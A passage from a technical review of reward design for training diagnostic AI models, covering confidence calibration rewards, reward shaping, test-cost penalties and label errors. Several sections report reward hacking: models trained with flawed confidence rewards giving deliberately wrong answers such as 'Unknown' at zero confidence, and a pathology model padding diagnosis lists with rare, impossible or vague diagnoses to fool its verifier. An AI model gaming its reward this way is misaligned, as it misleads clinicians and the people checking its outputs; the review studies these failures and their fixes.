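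The noise matters more if the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, Deka (2026) trained models to answer fixed-choice questions about biomedical texts. Models trained with a published recipe that combined the supervised loss with a reward from proper scoring rules were 2.5 to 3.0 points less accurate than those trained with the supervised loss alone. The division had made the noisy reward's contribution to the update 3.6 to 15 times too large, and a corrected version recovered most of the lost accuracy. Deka then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number fitted on separate labelled cases to make its probabilities more or less extreme. After that, every method had an ECE between 3.6% and 4.4%, and none was clearly better than ordinary supervised training.

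There is thus little reason to use reinforcement learning to calibrate a classifier that outputs one probability per diagnosis. Reinforcement learning makes more sense for a vision-language model that writes its reasoning, its answer and then a confidence such as "70%", because that confidence is generated as text and there is no known correct figure for the model to copy.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

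Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward for such a model. If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

Their theorem has two parts. First, whatever answer the model gives, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals the chance p that the answer is correct. Second, among answers with accurate confidence, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. The second part follows from the Brier score formula, because when q = p the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. For the lesion in the example, "melanoma" with 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, and "harmless" with 40% confidence earns 0.16.

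The Brier term alone would not be enough. It gives both of those answers the same score, −0.24, and a model that writes free text could score higher by giving an absurd answer, such as "fractured wrist", at 0% confidence. Because that answer is certain to be wrong, 0% confidence is perfectly accurate and scores 0.

Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score brings this problem back, even with the reward for correctness. "Melanoma" at 60% confidence would then average 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.07, while the absurd answer would still score 0. Damani and colleagues show that the theorem holds only for scoring rules with a bounded penalty, given a large enough reward for correctness.

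They tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter language model and HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with accompanying paragraphs. In two-thirds of the training questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. A model trained only for correctness reached 63.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed certainty would have the same ECE, because its calibration error would equal its error rate. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE fell to 0.03. A separate model trained to predict when the correctness-only model was right came fairly close, with an ECE of 0.07, but this required training and running a second large model.

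On six other question sets, the model trained with the combined reward had an average ECE of 0.21, much lower than the correctness-only model's 0.46. But this was seven times the combined-reward model's ECE on HotpotQA, so a hospital would still need to check calibration on its own patients.

A single confidence figure is also less useful in diagnosis than a full set of probabilities. If a model answers "ordinary mole" with 90% confidence, the other 10% might be on melanoma or on another harmless condition. With the 20-to-1 table, excision is the better choice only if that 10% is on melanoma.

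### Confidence in radiology reports

Another way to protect the answer is to leave it out of the training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer a question, held the answer fixed, and applied a logarithmic reward only to the confidence that followed. They kept q just short of 0 and 1 so that the penalty stayed finite. Because the reward does not train the answer, the model cannot learn to give absurd answers. They trained on general-knowledge questions, tested on sets that included medical examination questions, and report that the better calibration carried over to new tasks.

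The same group, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), applied the idea to chest X-rays in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model to write a report and then rate its confidence in the report from 0 to 10. The target for this rating was a score between 0 and 1 from another language model, which compared the report with the radiologist's. Training with the logarithmic reward on 3,000 examples changed only the model's confidence ratings, and report quality stayed about the same.

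| Method | ECE | Correlation with report score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Supervised training to write the score | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Separate predictor reading internal states | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.106 | 0.431 |

The correlations measure how well a model's ratings track differences in report quality, which the ECE alone does not show. The reports' average quality score was about 0.25, so a model that rated every report 0.25 would have an ECE near zero but be useless for deciding which ones to check. A correlation of 0.43 indicates a real but moderate ability to distinguish better reports from worse. The confidence intervals of the reward and the separate predictor overlap on both measures, so the main advantage of the reward may be convenience.

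Supervised training did worse because it treats each possible rating as an unrelated word, with 7 no closer to 8 than to 1. The problem was greater when the model rated individual sentences, for which the only targets were "supported" and "unsupported". Supervised training left the ECE at 0.446, about where it had started, while training with the reward lowered it to 0.239. On average, 42% of the 6,317 sentences matched the radiologist's report. The share rose to only 56% among the 2,106 sentences that the model rated 8 or higher, so a radiologist would still need to check those.

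The report-level training also improved calibration on a second collection of X-rays, where the ECE was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the untrained model. In a small check with three clinical raters and 50 reports, the correlation between the model's confidence and the raters' average judgement rose from 0.07 to 0.27. This was weaker than the correlation between the model's confidence and the automatic score it had been trained to predict.

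### CARE's linear reward

In *CARE*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about medical images. They measured confidence, C, as the average probability of the words in the answer, and added a calibration reward to the usual reward for correctness. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the calibration reward is C if the model is right and −0.5 × C if it is wrong.

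This is not a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected calibration reward is

p × C − 0.5 × (1 − p) × C = (1.5p − 0.5) × C,

which is again a straight line. Whenever p is above one-third, the reward is largest at full confidence, and whenever it is below, at zero. The lesion with a 60% chance of being melanoma should get a confidence of 1.

CARE nevertheless had the lowest ECE of the seven models that Du and colleagues compared, on all three of their benchmarks:

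| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 0.767 | 0.202 | 0.969 |
| SLAKE (mostly radiology) | 0.873 | 0.115 | 0.988 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 0.689 | 0.290 | 0.979 |

When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. If that holds for CARE, its average confidence was 97% to 99%, as the linear reward would encourage. The same calculation gives 97% to 100% for the untrained model. The lower ECE would then come from more accurate answers, with confidence almost unchanged. Du and colleagues interpret the lower ECE as better alignment of confidence with correctness, but they did not report a run without the calibration reward, which could have shown which explanation is right.

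*Separating Capability from Confidence* warns that rewarding a model's stated confidence together with its answer can push that confidence towards near-binary values. Its remedy is to train the medical model for correct answers only, freeze it, and fit small predictors to its internal states before and after it answers. These predictors were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence and could not affect its answers.

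### Confidence rewards that favour wrong answers

The absurd answer at 0% confidence also turns up in practice. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call it confidence reward hacking. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards, including on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed:

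| Reward | If correct | If wrong | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 0.0% | 0.0% |

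The flawed rewards did proportionally more damage on hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. With the doubled Brier term, a model earns a higher expected reward by giving a wrong answer at zero confidence whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic term, that threshold is about 65%. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. In diagnosis, these rewards would do the most damage on ambiguous cases.

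A flawed reward does not always lead to hacking. On the original HotpotQA, the doubled Brier term lowered accuracy only from 65.7% to 65.1%. Hacking also requires an answer that the model gives almost no chance of being right. A classifier restricted to "melanoma" and "harmless" has no such answer for an ambiguous lesion, but one that can choose among seven diagnoses or write free text usually has one.

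Tan and colleagues prove a general condition that rules out the incentive. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer at confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Their slopes must have the form

f′(q) = (q − 1) × h(q) and g′(q) = q × h(q),

with the same function h, which must never be positive. The slope of the expected reward is then h(q) × (q − p). If h is negative throughout, the expected reward rises until the stated confidence reaches the true probability and falls beyond it, which makes the rule strictly proper.

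The condition also requires f to be at least as large as g as confidence approaches zero. The gap between them can only grow as confidence rises, so a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence, and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. The reward of Damani and colleagues just passes, because f and g are both 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term fails the test because it lowers f to −1 while g stays at 0, and the logarithmic term fails because it sends f towards minus infinity. CARE's reward passes this second test but fails the slope test, so it encourages overconfidence without encouraging wrong answers.

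A developer who prefers the logarithmic score can still meet the condition by scaling the score down and limiting the range of confidence. Tan and colleagues divided the logarithmic term by ln 202, about 5.3, which satisfies the condition for confidences above 1/203. The model trained with this reward answered 62.7% of the easy questions and 20.9% of the hard ones correctly, almost the same as with the reward for correctness alone.

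## Rewarding a diagnosis reached in several steps

A program that can order tests before diagnosing a lesion, as a doctor can, needs a reward for the whole sequence of actions. Rewarding only the final diagnosis is simplest, but a program that orders ten needless tests before reaching the right answer then earns as much as one that orders the right test first. Early in training, the program may also rarely reach the right answer, and so rarely be rewarded. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps. These can speed up learning, but they can also teach the program to collect them instead of making the diagnosis.

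### Finding a brain tumour

Stember and Shalu (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning to detect brain lesions on MRI*, trained a program to move a marker across a brain scan until it reached a tumour. A radiologist had already examined each image while equipment tracked his eyes. The marker could stay still or move forwards or backwards along the points he had looked at, and it earned a reward at every step:

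| Action | Inside the tumour | Outside the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still | +2 | −4 |
| Move forwards | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Move backwards | +0.5 | −1.5 |

The penalty of 4 keeps the marker from stopping too early, and the reward of 2 makes it stop once it reaches the tumour. After training on 70 images, the program found the tumour in 85% of 30 test images, compared with about 7% for a supervised network that predicted the tumour's coordinates. However, the network could predict any point in the image, while the marker could only land where a radiologist had looked, which Stember and Shalu assumed included the tumour.

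Their later version, *Reinforcement learning using Deep Q networks and Q learning* (2022), did not use eye tracking. It divided each image into 16 squares and moved a marker the size of one square down or to the right, starting from the top left corner. Trained on 30 images, it found 70% of the tumours in 30 test images, compared with 11% for a supervised network. The scoring was again uneven, because the marker succeeded if any part of its square touched the tumour, while the supervised network had to place a single point inside it.

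### Thirty correct answers out of thirty

In *Deep reinforcement learning-based image classification achieves perfect testing set accuracy*, Stember and Shalu (2021) trained classifiers on 15 normal images and 15 with tumours, then tested them on another 30 in the same proportions. The reinforcement-learning classifier got all 30 right, while a supervised network with nearly the same architecture got 57% right. In a follow-up on whole brain volumes, *Deep reinforcement learning with automated label extraction from clinical reports* (2021), the reinforcement-learning classifier got 92% right and the supervised network got 66%.

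Stember and Shalu concluded that supervised learning overfits such a small training set, while reinforcement learning "learns general principles". In their 2020 paper, they had argued that a supervised network learns only where the lesion is, but a program trained on rewards also learns from all the places without a lesion. They therefore expected it to need fewer images and to work better on images from a new scanner.

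This explanation is plausible for the moving marker, which visits many positions in each image and receives a reward at each one, but it doesn't apply to the classifier. The classifier answered five times per training image, and its answers changed only the colour of an overlay. The most reward it could still earn was the same under either colour, so a right answer was always worth exactly 2 more than a wrong one, as it would be in a single step. With only two possible answers, a penalty for "normal" also gave the classifier the same information as the label "tumour". The classifier's advantage more likely came from other differences in training, such as the loss function, or from the coloured overlays, which gave the network slightly varied copies of each image.

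A perfect score on 30 images also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The usual 95% confidence interval extends down to 88.4%, because a classifier with that true accuracy has a 2.5% chance of getting all 30 right (0.884³⁰ ≈ 0.025). The gap between 100% and 57% is still too large to be luck, but it was measured between two networks on images from one public collection. It gives no evidence about new scanners, and Stember and Shalu later listed a test across hospitals as future work.

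### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. It can make collecting the intermediate rewards worth more than reaching the goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forwards earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1. Going one step forwards and one step back therefore gains 1 point, and a cyclist who circles forever eventually earns more than one who reaches the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles around its starting point.

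Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total from that start, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

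In diagnosis, the potential could be the probability that a fixed model assigns to the recorded diagnosis after each test result. Suppose three tests move this probability from 30% to 60%, then down to 40%, then up to 70%. Without discounting, the bonuses are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.3, and the remaining 0.7 is subtracted when the case ends, for a total of −0.3. If the designer rewarded the rises but ignored the falls, this sequence would earn 0.6 and a single test that raised the probability from 30% to 70% would earn only 0.4, so the program would get more reward by ordering a confusing test first.

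Potential-based shaping affects only how quickly the program learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a Q-learning program with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, and a bad one can slow it down.

For the same reason, this kind of shaping can't help with a single-image classifier, where it adds the same constant to every answer. It also doesn't help in GRPO if the algorithm adds up the rewards for each attempt at a case. All the attempts start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. An intermediate reward that has any effect there must change how the attempts rank, so the designer has to check that clinicians would agree with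 the new ranking.

### Charging for tests

Sometimes the ranking should change. Patients and hospitals want a correct diagnosis without needless tests, so the reward should include a penalty for each test.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, trained a program that either orders another panel of laboratory tests or ends the case by answering "positive" or "negative". They wanted the highest F1 score for any given budget. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of positive answers that are right. If TP and TN are the true positives and true negatives as shares of all patients, then

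F1 = 2TP / (1 + TP − TN).

No reward for individual patients adds up to this score, because the value of one more correct diagnosis depends on the results for everyone else. Yu and colleagues got around the problem by observing that F1 rises with both TP and TN. Among all policies that stay within the budget and find at least as many true positives, the one with the best F1 must therefore also have the most true negatives. They proved that such a policy maximises

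TN + λ × TP + ρ × cost

for some λ of at least 0 and some ρ of at most 0. These are ordinary rewards: 1 for a true negative, λ for a true positive, and a charge for each panel in proportion to its price. Yu and colleagues trained policies for 190 pairs of λ and ρ and kept those with the best F1 at each cost. They call this reward shaping too, but unlike the bonuses of Ng and colleagues it changes the best policy on purpose.

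| Task | Reinforcement learning | Best model with all panels | Best model with two fixed panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ferritin | 0.624 at $62 | 0.627 at $290 | 0.585 at $74 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.495 at $97 | 0.494 at $591 | 0.491 at $92 |
| Death from sepsis | 0.562 at $90 | 0.517 at $591 | 0.502 at $92 |

The table gives F1 and the average cost of testing. The savings over ordering every test are large, but for kidney injury, little of the saving comes from choosing tests for each patient. The arterial blood gas panel accounts for $473 of the $591 cost of ordering everything, and a supervised model that skipped it for everyone did almost as well for slightly less money. Choosing tests individually helped more in the other two tasks.

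Maximising F1 also implies a judgement about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. With rewards of λ and 1, the threshold for answering "positive" is 1/(1 + λ). Differentiating the formula shows that λ equals (1 − TN)/TP at the best F1, which makes the threshold half the F1 score. For ferritin the threshold is about 31%, so a missed case counts as 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio depends on how well the tests separate sick patients from healthy ones, not on how much a missed case harms a patient. The skin clinic's threshold of 4.8% would maximise F1 only if the best achievable F1 were about 0.095, which is very poor. A clinic that knows its own ratio could use the same method without F1 by fixing λ at that ratio, which is 20 for the skin clinic, and varying only the penalty for tests.

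### Step rewards for a language model

A language model can request tests in free text. *CDPR* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 23,377 hospital cases that record the tests, their prices and the final diagnosis. When trained using GRPO with a reward for the final diagnosis alone, the model diagnosed 47.3% of 750 test cases correctly, and the tests it requested cost an average of $52.30.

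Peng and colleagues then added a reward for individual decisions. Their procedure finds points where repeated sampling produces different next actions. It takes up to four of the most common actions and continues the case from each one four times, for at most three steps. Each continuation scores 1 for a correct diagnosis, minus penalties for the number of tests, their total price and any requests for unavailable tests. The reward for the action the model took is that action's average score minus the average for all the candidates. With this addition, accuracy rose to 53.1% and spending fell to $36.65.

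All three penalties were necessary. Without the penalty for price, the model ordered about as many tests as it did with all three but spent $79.20. Without the penalty for the number of tests, it ordered 4.1 per patient instead of 2.1. Every version missing one penalty spent more than the model with no step rewards.

The penalty for requesting unavailable tests may partly teach the model to imitate the original doctors' choices. The training procedure compares each request with the list of tests in that patient's record, so a sensible test that those doctors never ordered can count as unavailable. The method also does less to identify good decisions than its description suggests. Peng and colleagues add up the step rewards for each work-up before GRPO compares it with the others, so every action in a work-up gets the same advantage. The step rewards affect which work-ups rank higher, but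 training still reinforces a wasteful test in a good work-up.

How much to spend on a diagnosis is a matter of judgement. On cases from a private hospital, the model was right 30.1% of the time at a cost of $16.58 per patient, while a larger model, DiagAgent-14B, was right 34.2% of the time at $263.17. Peng and colleagues prefer the cheaper result. But the larger model costs roughly $6,000 more per additional correct diagnosis, which a hospital might gladly pay if the diagnosis were a treatable cancer.

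### Rewarding a ranked list

A doctor usually has several possible diagnoses in mind before choosing a test. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to diagnose pathology cases in several steps. The model uses the patient's history and a description of the tissue to list up to ten diagnoses, the most probable first, and requests tests to tell them apart. It then receives results and gives a final diagnosis.

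If the correct diagnosis is in position i of a list of n, the reward is

e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)),

and if it is missing, the reward is 0. The temperature τ controls how steeply the reward falls from one position to the next. For a list of five:

| Position of the correct diagnosis | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.715 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.259 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.133 |
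| 4 | 0.017 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

Hua and colleagues used 0.8 for training cases with only the initial information and 1.5 for those with test results. They added a bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that could distinguish the listed diagnoses. They then compared this reward with two fixed temperatures and with a hit-or-miss reward, which gives 1 if the correct diagnosis is anywhere in the list:

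| Reward | Correct diagnosis in initial list | Correct final diagnosis | Average length of initial list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

Under the hit-or-miss reward, an extra diagnosis can raise the score but never lower it, so the model filled its lists almost to the limit of ten. The chosen reward gave shorter lists that contained the correct diagnosis slightly more often. The better final accuracy is harder to explain, since neither fixed temperature improved it much. Hua and colleagues argue that the model needs to explore at first and commit later. They may be right, but they report only one result for each setting, so some of the gain could be ordinary variation between training runs. Model size also affected the accuracy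 of the final diagnosis more than the reward did. A supervised model with 32 billion parameters got 48.9% right, compared with 30.1% for a supervised model the same size as Hua and colleagues' model.

Hua and colleagues mistakenly describe the hit-or-miss reward as the limit of their formula as the temperature τ approaches 0. In that limit, the reward is 1 for first place and 0 for every other place. As τ grows, the reward for every place in a list of n approaches 1/n. No temperature gives every place a reward of 1, as the hit-or-miss reward does, so the lists of 9.56 diagnoses do not show what a very low temperature would do.

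Oddly, apart from the bonus for useful tests, the formula also gives the highest expected reward for listing only the most likely diagnosis. The rewards for the positions in a list add up to 1, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the diagnoses' probabilities and can't exceed the largest of them. If three diagnoses have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, naming only the first gives an expected reward of 0.50, while listing all three at τ = 0.8 gives 0.44.

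The trained model was far from that, probably because adding entries beyond the first few barely lowers the reward. At τ = 0.8, a correct first diagnosis earns 1 on its own, 0.777 in a list of two, 0.715 in a list of five and 0.713 in a list of ten. Once a model usually lists five diagnoses, training does little to stop it from listing ten.

### Simulated test results

Only 287 of the 959 training cases came with real test results, so Hua and colleagues built a simulator to supply the rest. It first copies any requested results that appear in the case report. It looks for the others in a database linking 1,629 diseases to 465 tissue markers, and if that fails, a language model generates them. The simulator randomly drops some of the less certain results to imitate failed tests.

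The simulator's language model is given the correct diagnosis to keep the test results consistent, but those results can then reveal the diagnosis. In one published example, the patient had Kaposi sarcoma, a tumour caused by the virus HHV-8. The trained model listed ten diagnoses, none of them Kaposi sarcoma, and ordered molecular tests without naming a target. The simulator returned a positive result for HHV-8, and the model then gave the correct diagnosis. A real laboratory would have needed to be told which target to test for. Final accuracy may therefore be higher with simulated results than it would be with a real laboratory.

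The simulator also did not run during reinforcement learning. Hua and colleagues prepared the follow-up cases in advance and used another language model to judge whether the requested tests were reasonable. Training therefore consisted of two separate one-step problems and gave the model no feedback on whether a different test would have led to a better diagnosis.

### Rare diseases and vague answers

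Hua and colleagues found two forms of reward hacking. In one, the model added rare diseases to every list of diagnoses because they had occasionally been correct in training. Some of these diagnoses were impossible, such as one that did not fit the patient's sex. In the other, the model gave diagnoses so broad that the verifier, a 32-billion-parameter language model, accepted them as matches for many diseases.

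To fix this, they added a penalty of 0.3 and gave the verifier new instructions. The verifier now checks for impossible additions, which are diagnoses that do not exist or that clearly contradict the true one, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer. It also rejects a diagnosis as too vague if it fits both the true diagnosis and most of the similar but incorrect ones considered in the original case report. If any entry fails either check, the verifier rejects the whole list, and the model loses the reward even if another entry is correct.

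These rules penalize the worst padding, but the model can still list a rare disease that is merely unlikely without penalty. The check for vagueness also needs a list of alternatives from the case report, which only 384 of the 959 training cases had. In Hua and colleagues' own examples, the trained model still padded its lists. For a man with liver cancer, it listed hepatocellular carcinoma, cholangiocarcinoma, lymphoma and acinar cell carcinoma, then each of them again with "metastatic" in front, along with "metastatic cancer". The list for the patient with Kaposi sarcoma included "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is a benign growth that does not spread.

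## Checking what the reward counts as correct

A classifier is rewarded for matching a reference label or satisfying a verifier, and either can be wrong about the disease. In the skin clinic, a "melanoma" label in the training data may mean that a pathologist diagnosed melanoma from a tissue sample, or that a program found the word in a report. If the label is wrong, the classifier receives more reward for repeating the error than for making the correct diagnosis. The reward is then misspecified, even if the clinicians chose the values in the reward table carefully.

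### How often pathologists agree

Biopsy is usually the most trusted source of labels. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies and compared the 6,900 readings with the diagnoses of a three-member expert panel. They agreed in 75.3% of readings, but the rate varied widely by diagnosis:

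| Panel's diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Atypia (abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |

The overall figure probably understates agreement in everyday practice, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose cases so that 60% were atypia or carcinoma in situ, and they supplied only one slide per case. The panel's diagnoses were also uncertain, since its members had agreed unanimously on only 75% of the cases before they discussed the rest.

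Experts also disagree about melanoma. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight experts to classify 792 suspicious lesions from German hospitals as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas. No diagnosis won a majority for 33% of invasive melanomas up to 1 mm thick, compared with under 3.5% of thicker ones. When there was no majority, the most experienced pathologist alone chose the label.

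The panel also changed 118 of the local pathologists' diagnoses, or 14.9%. Some of these changes, such as the 27 from invasive to non-invasive melanoma, would not matter to a classifier that only separates melanomas from other lesions. But at least 56 moved a lesion into or out of the melanoma category, and 41 of those moved it out. A classifier trained on the local labels would therefore have learned to call somewhat more lesions melanoma than the panel did.

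### Labels from doctors, reports and follow-up

A doctor's opinion without a biopsy is cheaper but less reliable. In the same German study, the dermatologists' initial impressions differed from the panel's diagnoses in 33.5% of cases. All these lesions were suspicious enough to remove, so the error rate for ordinary moles should be much lower.

For large collections of scans, developers often use a program to extract labels from the radiologists' reports. These labels reflect anything the radiologist missed, along with the program's own mistakes and conventions, such as how it records "possible pneumonia". *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) trained a small vision-language model with GRPO on chest X-ray labels. The gains carried over to a test collection with the same labelling scheme but not to data labelled differently. The paper attributes this to the model learning patterns specific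 to the scheme. This is plausible, but data with different labels usually also come from different hospitals, so differences in patients and scanners may explain part of the drop.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the labels in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They audited MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. To create the labels, its developers had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts and used scripts to do the arithmetic. At least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and one script counted part of a coma score twice.

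Ye and colleagues then used GRPO to train two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 4,593 cases, one with the original labels and one with labels recalculated by a newer model. On 50 cases that physicians had worked out, accuracy rose from 28% to 38.4% with the original labels and to 51.9% with the recalculated ones. These cases were drawn from those where the two sets of labels differed most, which exaggerates the typical effect. On 887 test cases, the gap between the two trained models was 8.7 points, but the recalculated labels also served as the answer key there, which favoured the model trained on them.

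Follow-up can supply labels for patients who never had a biopsy, though even the 18 months or more of unchanged images that Barata and colleagues relied on could miss a very slow-growing melanoma. Follow-up must also include people who tested negative. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven used a cancer registry to follow up women with negative screening results. The other six counted only cancers found by screening, so a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists overlooked would not have counted as a miss.

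### When only suspicious lesions are biopsied

Verification bias arises when the result of the test under study affects who receives the definitive test. Suppose the skin clinic biopsies all 270 lesions that its classifier flags, but only a random tenth of the 730 that it dismisses. Those 73 lesions would include about one of the ten missed melanomas. Calculated from the biopsied lesions alone, sensitivity would be 90 out of 91, or 99%, when it is really 90%. Specificity would be 72 out of 252, or 29%, when it is really 80%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* likewise describes how leaving out unverified patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

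The clinic could correct for this by counting each biopsied lesion from the dismissed group ten times. This gives the right answer on average, but each estimate depends on very few melanomas. The random tenth has a 35% chance of containing no missed melanoma, in which case the estimated sensitivity would be 100%. If it contained two, the estimate would be 82%. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that such corrections fail when there are few false negatives, as is the case with a sensitive classifier.

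Selective biopsy also limits which patients the classifier learns from. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* describes an appendicitis model trained on 551 children who had all had surgery. It could learn nothing about children whose doctors had decided against operating, although doctors would most want help with uncertain cases. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* found that this kind of selection was the most common source of bias in studies of thyroid nodules, because usually only the nodules that surgeons removed had a tissue diagnosis. It concluded that AI's reported performance was probably optimistic.

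Using a second kind of label for the remaining patients covers more of them but introduces other errors. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, sensitivity and specificity are both overestimated when patients with positive results get a better reference test than those with negative results. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns of another problem when a molecular test helps define which nodules are benign and is also an input to the model. The model can then earn its reward by copying the test result, even when that result is wrong.

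### Diseases that would never have caused harm

Even a correct label can be a poor target for the reward if the disease would never have harmed the patient. Detecting such a disease is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false positive because, as *Lost in digitization* explains, the abnormality meets the pathological criteria for the disease. A better biopsy would therefore not solve the problem.

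The criteria can also change. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study in which pathologists, without knowing the original diagnoses, re-examined lesions diagnosed 20 years earlier. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions originally called atypical moles. A classifier trained on the new labels would learn to flag more of these borderline lesions, and it would receive the full reward for each one whether or not the patient benefited. The evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* considers whether some carcinoma in situ of the breast should still be called cancer.

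The 20-to-1 reward table penalizes every missed melanoma as if it were harmful. Suppose half of the thin lesions that pathologists label melanoma would never have caused harm. For a thin lesion, the chance of a harmful melanoma is then half the chance of a labelled one, so excision becomes worthwhile at a labelled-melanoma probability of 9.5% instead of 4.8%. A designer could give thin melanomas their own row in the table, with a smaller penalty for a miss. Setting that penalty would require studies of patient outcomes, because a photograph with a pathologist's label doesn't show whether the lesion would have caused harm.

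### Health-care cost in place of illness

The clearest measured case of a wrong target comes from a supervised risk score, not from reinforcement learning or diagnosis. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care and the health system spent less on them than on White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

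Cost had looked like a good substitute for illness by some measures of predictive accuracy. Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw in using it by comparing the algorithm's scores with separate evidence of health, such as signs of uncontrolled disease. A test set labelled with costs could not have revealed this flaw, because the algorithm predicted costs as intended. A reinforcement-learning system rewarded for predicting cost would have the same flaw.

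### Which label errors change the best answer

Label errors do not always change what a classifier should answer. Suppose a fraction e of all labels is wrong, regardless of the kind of lesion. If a lesion has a true probability p of being melanoma, the probability that its label is "melanoma" is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

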